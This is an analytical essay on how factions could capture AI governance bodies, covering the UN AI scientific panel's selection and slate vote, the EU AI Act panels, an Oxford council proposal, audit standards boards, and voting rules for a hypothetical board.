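A faction would have gained little by flooding the pool with applicants, a tactic that can work against a lottery, because the Secretary-General could ignore any application. The important decision was the cut from 2,600 names to 40, or about one in 65. According to Newsday, three UN organisations reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

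The same three organisations now supply staff for the panel's secretariat. Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical work, partly because its agencies compete for money and mandates. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knew the arguments well, though from one side. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and nobody at the UN has to approve the panel's findings. But an agency that wanted a sympathetic panel would have had its best opportunity earlier, when it was reviewing the candidates. This weakness in the design doesn't show that any agency exploited it.

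Governments also disagreed about their own part in the process. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted more involvement in nominating experts and a limited role in guiding the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed giving governments any channel to influence it. The resolution let governments suggest names and vote at the end.

### A vote on the whole list

The UN General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the AI panel on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to two. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States requested the recorded vote, that the United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Newsday reports that she also complained about "the non-transparent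 way" the UN had chosen the panel.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting against the other 39 experts, so it abstained. Mexico's delegate regretted that anyone had requested a vote "on the list as a whole".

A yes-or-no vote on a whole list of candidates moves power from the voters to whoever writes the list. Suppose 70 of the 119 governments that voted for or against the list had disliked the same five names but still preferred this panel to none. Those five people would have lost separate votes but won seats as part of the list.

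The influence of whoever writes the list depends on what happens if voters reject it. Voters can refuse a bad list without much delay if a new one has to arrive within a month, but they may accept several people they distrust if a rejection means a year without a panel. The resolution called for appointments "in a time-bound manner" but contained no rule for what would happen if the Assembly refused.

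The same rule makes it less useful to capture the voters. Abstentions don't count towards a majority in the Assembly, so 60 of the 119 votes would have defeated the list. But a company that won over 60 governments still could not have added an expert of its choice. It could only have forced the Secretary-General to try again, and hoped that he would offer names it preferred to avoid a second defeat. He might also have made concessions before the first vote, when nobody outside the negotiations would have seen them.

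Separate votes on each name would have let Ukraine oppose one candidate, but they would also have let a majority of governments remove any researcher who had criticised them. A slate protects independent critics as well as candidates with conflicts of interest, so the case for it depends on how much the voters trust whoever drew it up.

### Limits on nationality and employer

No more than two members of the United Nations' AI panel may share a nationality or an affiliation, which limits any one country or employer to 5 per cent of the seats. The UN's *Panel Members* lists two people each from the United States, China and Germany, and two each from Princeton University and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university.

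The UN panel's limits on nationality and affiliation do less to restrict an industry. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The UN lists them under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so none takes one of the two American places. Each has a different employer, so the limit on affiliations doesn't affect them either. In principle, 20 companies could fill the whole panel with two employees each.

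Four of the 40 members are far short of the 21 needed for a majority. They may understand current AI systems better than colleagues who have never worked at a company that builds them, and a few well-informed people can strongly influence a report without outvoting anyone, especially if they write the first draft. The resolution did not set the panel's working methods. Oweke says the panel's leaders, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, are responsible for setting them. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs.

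The resolution requires every candidate to disclose conflicts of interest, and members to keep disclosing them, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A week later, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised the report for containing no declarations of individual members' interests. The preliminary report listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions.

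Tucker and colleagues said plainly that this was not evidence of capture, but they objected that outsiders could not check. They wanted the panel to publish each member's declaration, set up a standing committee on conflicts and adopt rules on when members must stand aside. They also recommended pooling donations, so that no government could link its money to a particular piece of work. Knowing a donor's name is of limited use unless readers also know how much of the panel's work the donor paid for.

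In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties would be a good reason to publish the declarations of interest and ask some members to stand aside, but they would not by themselves show that a donor had decided who joined the panel or what it concluded.

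### The Oxford proposal for a council of states

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a two-tier version of the panel before the UN settled on the panel's design. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three years, and the Secretary-General would draw up a slate of 15 to 20 experts for the council to approve.

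They were revising a UN draft of March 2025 that had a different pair of bodies: the Assembly would have elected a committee of 40 individuals, and the Secretary-General would have appointed a separate committee of 20 experts. The UN adopted neither plan. Its final resolution put all the experts on one panel and had the full Assembly vote on them.

Morse and colleagues list a two-thirds majority as the council's voting rule, though they discuss it mainly for reports. If it also applied to the slate of experts, 27 states could approve the slate and 14 could block it. Under a simple majority, 21 could approve it and 20 could block it by forcing a tie. The higher threshold makes it harder to approve a biased slate, but easier for a minority to block a good one.

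If the council could pick the experts itself by majority vote, 21 states could fill every place. If it can only approve or reject a slate, those states have only a veto. However, Morse and colleagues say the council would approve the final set "in coordination with" the UN's digital office, so states might still bargain over names. Fourteen states that could block every slate would be in a strong position to ask for two or three places in return for their support.

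A faction might win those 14 seats in the Assembly's vote. One option in the proposal reserves three or four seats for each region and opens the rest to a general election. With the UN's five regional groups, that would leave 20 to 25 open seats. If the Assembly filled them by winner-take-all voting, a bloc of 97 states could win them all, enough to block a slate under either rule. Assembling that bloc would take far more diplomatic effort than recruiting 97 voters, but governments often trade votes at the UN.

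A faction might not need to influence the choice of experts, because the council would also approve the experts' annual report. Twenty-seven states could change its wording, and 14 could block its approval. Morse and colleagues thought governments would be more likely to use a report they had endorsed. They rejected the climate panel's reliance on consensus because it lets a single government delay approval, and an annual report on AI could not wait. Any state that lost a vote could record its dissent in a footnote.

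The proposal has stricter rules than the UN about who can serve as an expert. It would exclude from its expert committee anyone who currently works in government or industry, or who earns substantial consulting income from either. This would have ruled out the four UN panel members employed by American technology companies. Former employees could serve, and each working group of 15 to 20 specialists could include up to three people with industry ties. A separate council of companies would advise the experts but have no vote in choosing them.

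Morse and colleagues also wanted the leading AI countries to have automatic seats on the council, since the panel would lose credibility without them. Those countries are home to the largest developers and may want to protect them. The proposal excludes company employees from the expert committee but gives the companies' home governments a vote on who joins the committee.

One cited precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members elect a council of 36 states that appoints an expert commission on air navigation. It shows that governments can run a technical body this way. It is weaker evidence that such a body would resist capture, because aviation rules don't decide which of a handful of companies may release a product worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

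### The European Union's two bodies

The European Commission, the EU executive, chose the members of both bodies that advise on the EU's AI Act. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. One body is a scientific panel of 60 experts who advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models. The panel can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk.

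More than 1,000 people applied for the 60 places, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where one of the new members is a professor. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, every country in the EU, the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association must have at least one expert, and none may have more than three. That maximum is 5 per cent of the places, the same share that the UN allows one nationality.

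Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that experts on the EU panel can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, during their term. An employee of Google DeepMind or Meta can therefore sit on the UN panel but not on the EU's. The ban doesn't cover people who recently left an AI provider or hope to join one after their two-year term. The Commission must also publish the experts' declarations of interest.

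Under these rules, a faction would influence the panel mainly through the Commission. A company that wanted a friendly panel would need to influence the officials who compare the applicants, and could do so again when the experts' terms came up for renewal. 31 of the panel's 60 experts could decide whom to recommend as chair, but the Commission appoints the chair. The panel's advice may matter most in an emergency. The Commission lists a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models.

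The other EU body, the advisory forum, represents organisations with an interest in the law. Five European agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats. The Commission chose another 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. These members come from industry, start-ups, civil society and universities, and serve two-year terms.

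The selection was slow and hard to follow. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the Commission had still not announced the result. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups and researchers said they had asked the AI Office several times for an explanation and received too little information. The forum met on 19 June 2026, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), which holds one of the permanent seats.

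The law requires a balance between the different interests, but ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* counts only 36 registered non-profits among the 174 members, or about a fifth. ECNL defends civil society organisations, so it had an interest in a larger share for non-profits. Companies don't necessarily have a majority, because universities and others hold seats too. But if all 179 members voted and a simple majority decided, the 36 non-profits would need 54 allies to win.

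ECNL noted that the forum's voting rules were still undecided, and these could matter as much as the number of seats. Under majority voting, companies and their trade associations might outvote the non-profits on every question. If the forum required consensus, a small group from either side could weaken advice it disliked. Letting members publish dissenting opinions would protect the minority without giving it a veto, and would show the Commission who disagreed and why.

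### Who would set the rules for AI audits

A small group can also capture an audit through the standards that auditors follow. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent board to write and update standards for AI audits, arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Within about a year, for example, ChatGPT moved to new underlying models and began handling images, so a test designed for the original product would have missed much of what the later one could do.

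They also distrust industry-written standards, which they consider especially open to capture. They point out that aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicine all have independent bodies to maintain standards. Their proposed board would examine the finished model, how the company builds it and whether its staff take safety seriously. It would keep consulting developers, auditors, governments and the public.

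The proposed board would be an attractive target because a faction that controlled it could weaken every audit at once, even if the auditors were honest, by leaving out a test that the faction's members expected to fail. Frequent updates would keep the standards useful but would give companies repeated chances to lobby for softer ones. The choice of board members would therefore matter more than the choice of any one auditor. Developers have information that the board needs, but they can provide it as witnesses without voting.

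Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who approves the people who check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. If several organisations won approval, developers could have gone to the most lenient. As introduced, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would have made bad auditors easier to trace, but a company could still have picked a friendly one from the register. Neither original text relied on an elected board, so a group seeking influence would have had to win over the attorney general under SB 813 and the company's own managers under AB 1405.

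### A hypothetical board with four chambers

None of these bodies lets interest groups elect its members, but future founders might try it. An AI safety board, for example, might have eight directors and separate chambers for developers, governments, researchers and civil society. This board and its factions are invented only to compare voting rules.

In the two-tier version, each chamber elects five members of a 20-seat council, and a majority of the council chooses all eight directors. A developer faction wins all five seats in its own chamber, all five in the researchers' chamber and one in the civil society chamber. With 11 of the 20 votes, it chooses every director, even if the governments' chamber voted unanimously against it.

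In the direct version, each chamber elects two directors itself. The same faction wins both seats in each of the two chambers it controls, which gives it four directors. It has roughly a fifth of the votes in the civil society chamber, which is not enough for a seat. It would need just over a third under proportional voting for two seats.

Proportional voting in the council produces the same result as direct election. With 20 councillors electing eight directors, the quota is a ninth of the votes, or about 2.2. The faction's 11 votes make just under five quotas, so it can be sure of only four directors. Its nine opponents have just over four quotas and can elect the other four if they all rank one another's candidates above the faction's. Twelve votes would guarantee the faction a fifth director.

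A weaker faction that holds only the developers' chamber has five council votes. If the council elects directors by majority vote, the other 15 councillors can keep the faction off the board. It would be sure of two directors if the council used proportional voting or if directors were elected directly.

| Developer faction's council seats | Directors if the council chooses by majority | Directors if the council chooses proportionally | Directors if each chamber elects two |
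|---|---|---|---|
| 5: its own chamber | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10: its own chamber and one other | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 11: two chambers and one seat in a third | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The table shows how many directors the faction can be sure of if its councillors stay loyal. With a majority council, an eleventh vote gives the faction all eight directors, so a faction with ten would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten one more councillor. Under the other two methods, that councillor would not change the result.

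Two directors for the developers' chamber would not necessarily be capture, since the founders gave developers a quarter of the board.

The majority council looks better if the chambers elect their councillors proportionally. Suppose the faction has 80 per cent of the vote in two chambers and none in the others. It is sure of four councillors from each of the two, or eight, which is three short of a majority. The other councillors can therefore keep the faction off the board entirely, provided that none of them makes a deal with it. In a direct election, the faction would still get four directors, because just over two thirds of a chamber's vote is enough to take both of that chamber's seats.

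Four of the eight directors may also be enough for the faction, depending on how the board handles ties. If a company needs board approval to release a model, the other four directors can block the release. But if the release goes ahead unless a majority objects, the faction's four directors can stop the board from objecting. A founder who expects developers to win half the seats should make board approval a condition of release, or add a ninth director whom no single chamber can choose.

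The founders could instead have an outside official propose all eight directors and let the council only accept or reject the list. A faction with 11 votes could reject any list but could not write one. If approval needed two thirds of the council, or 14 votes, a faction with seven votes could reject any list. The process would also need a deadline and a fallback, such as keeping the old directors in office for three months, so that the faction could not leave the board empty by rejecting every list.
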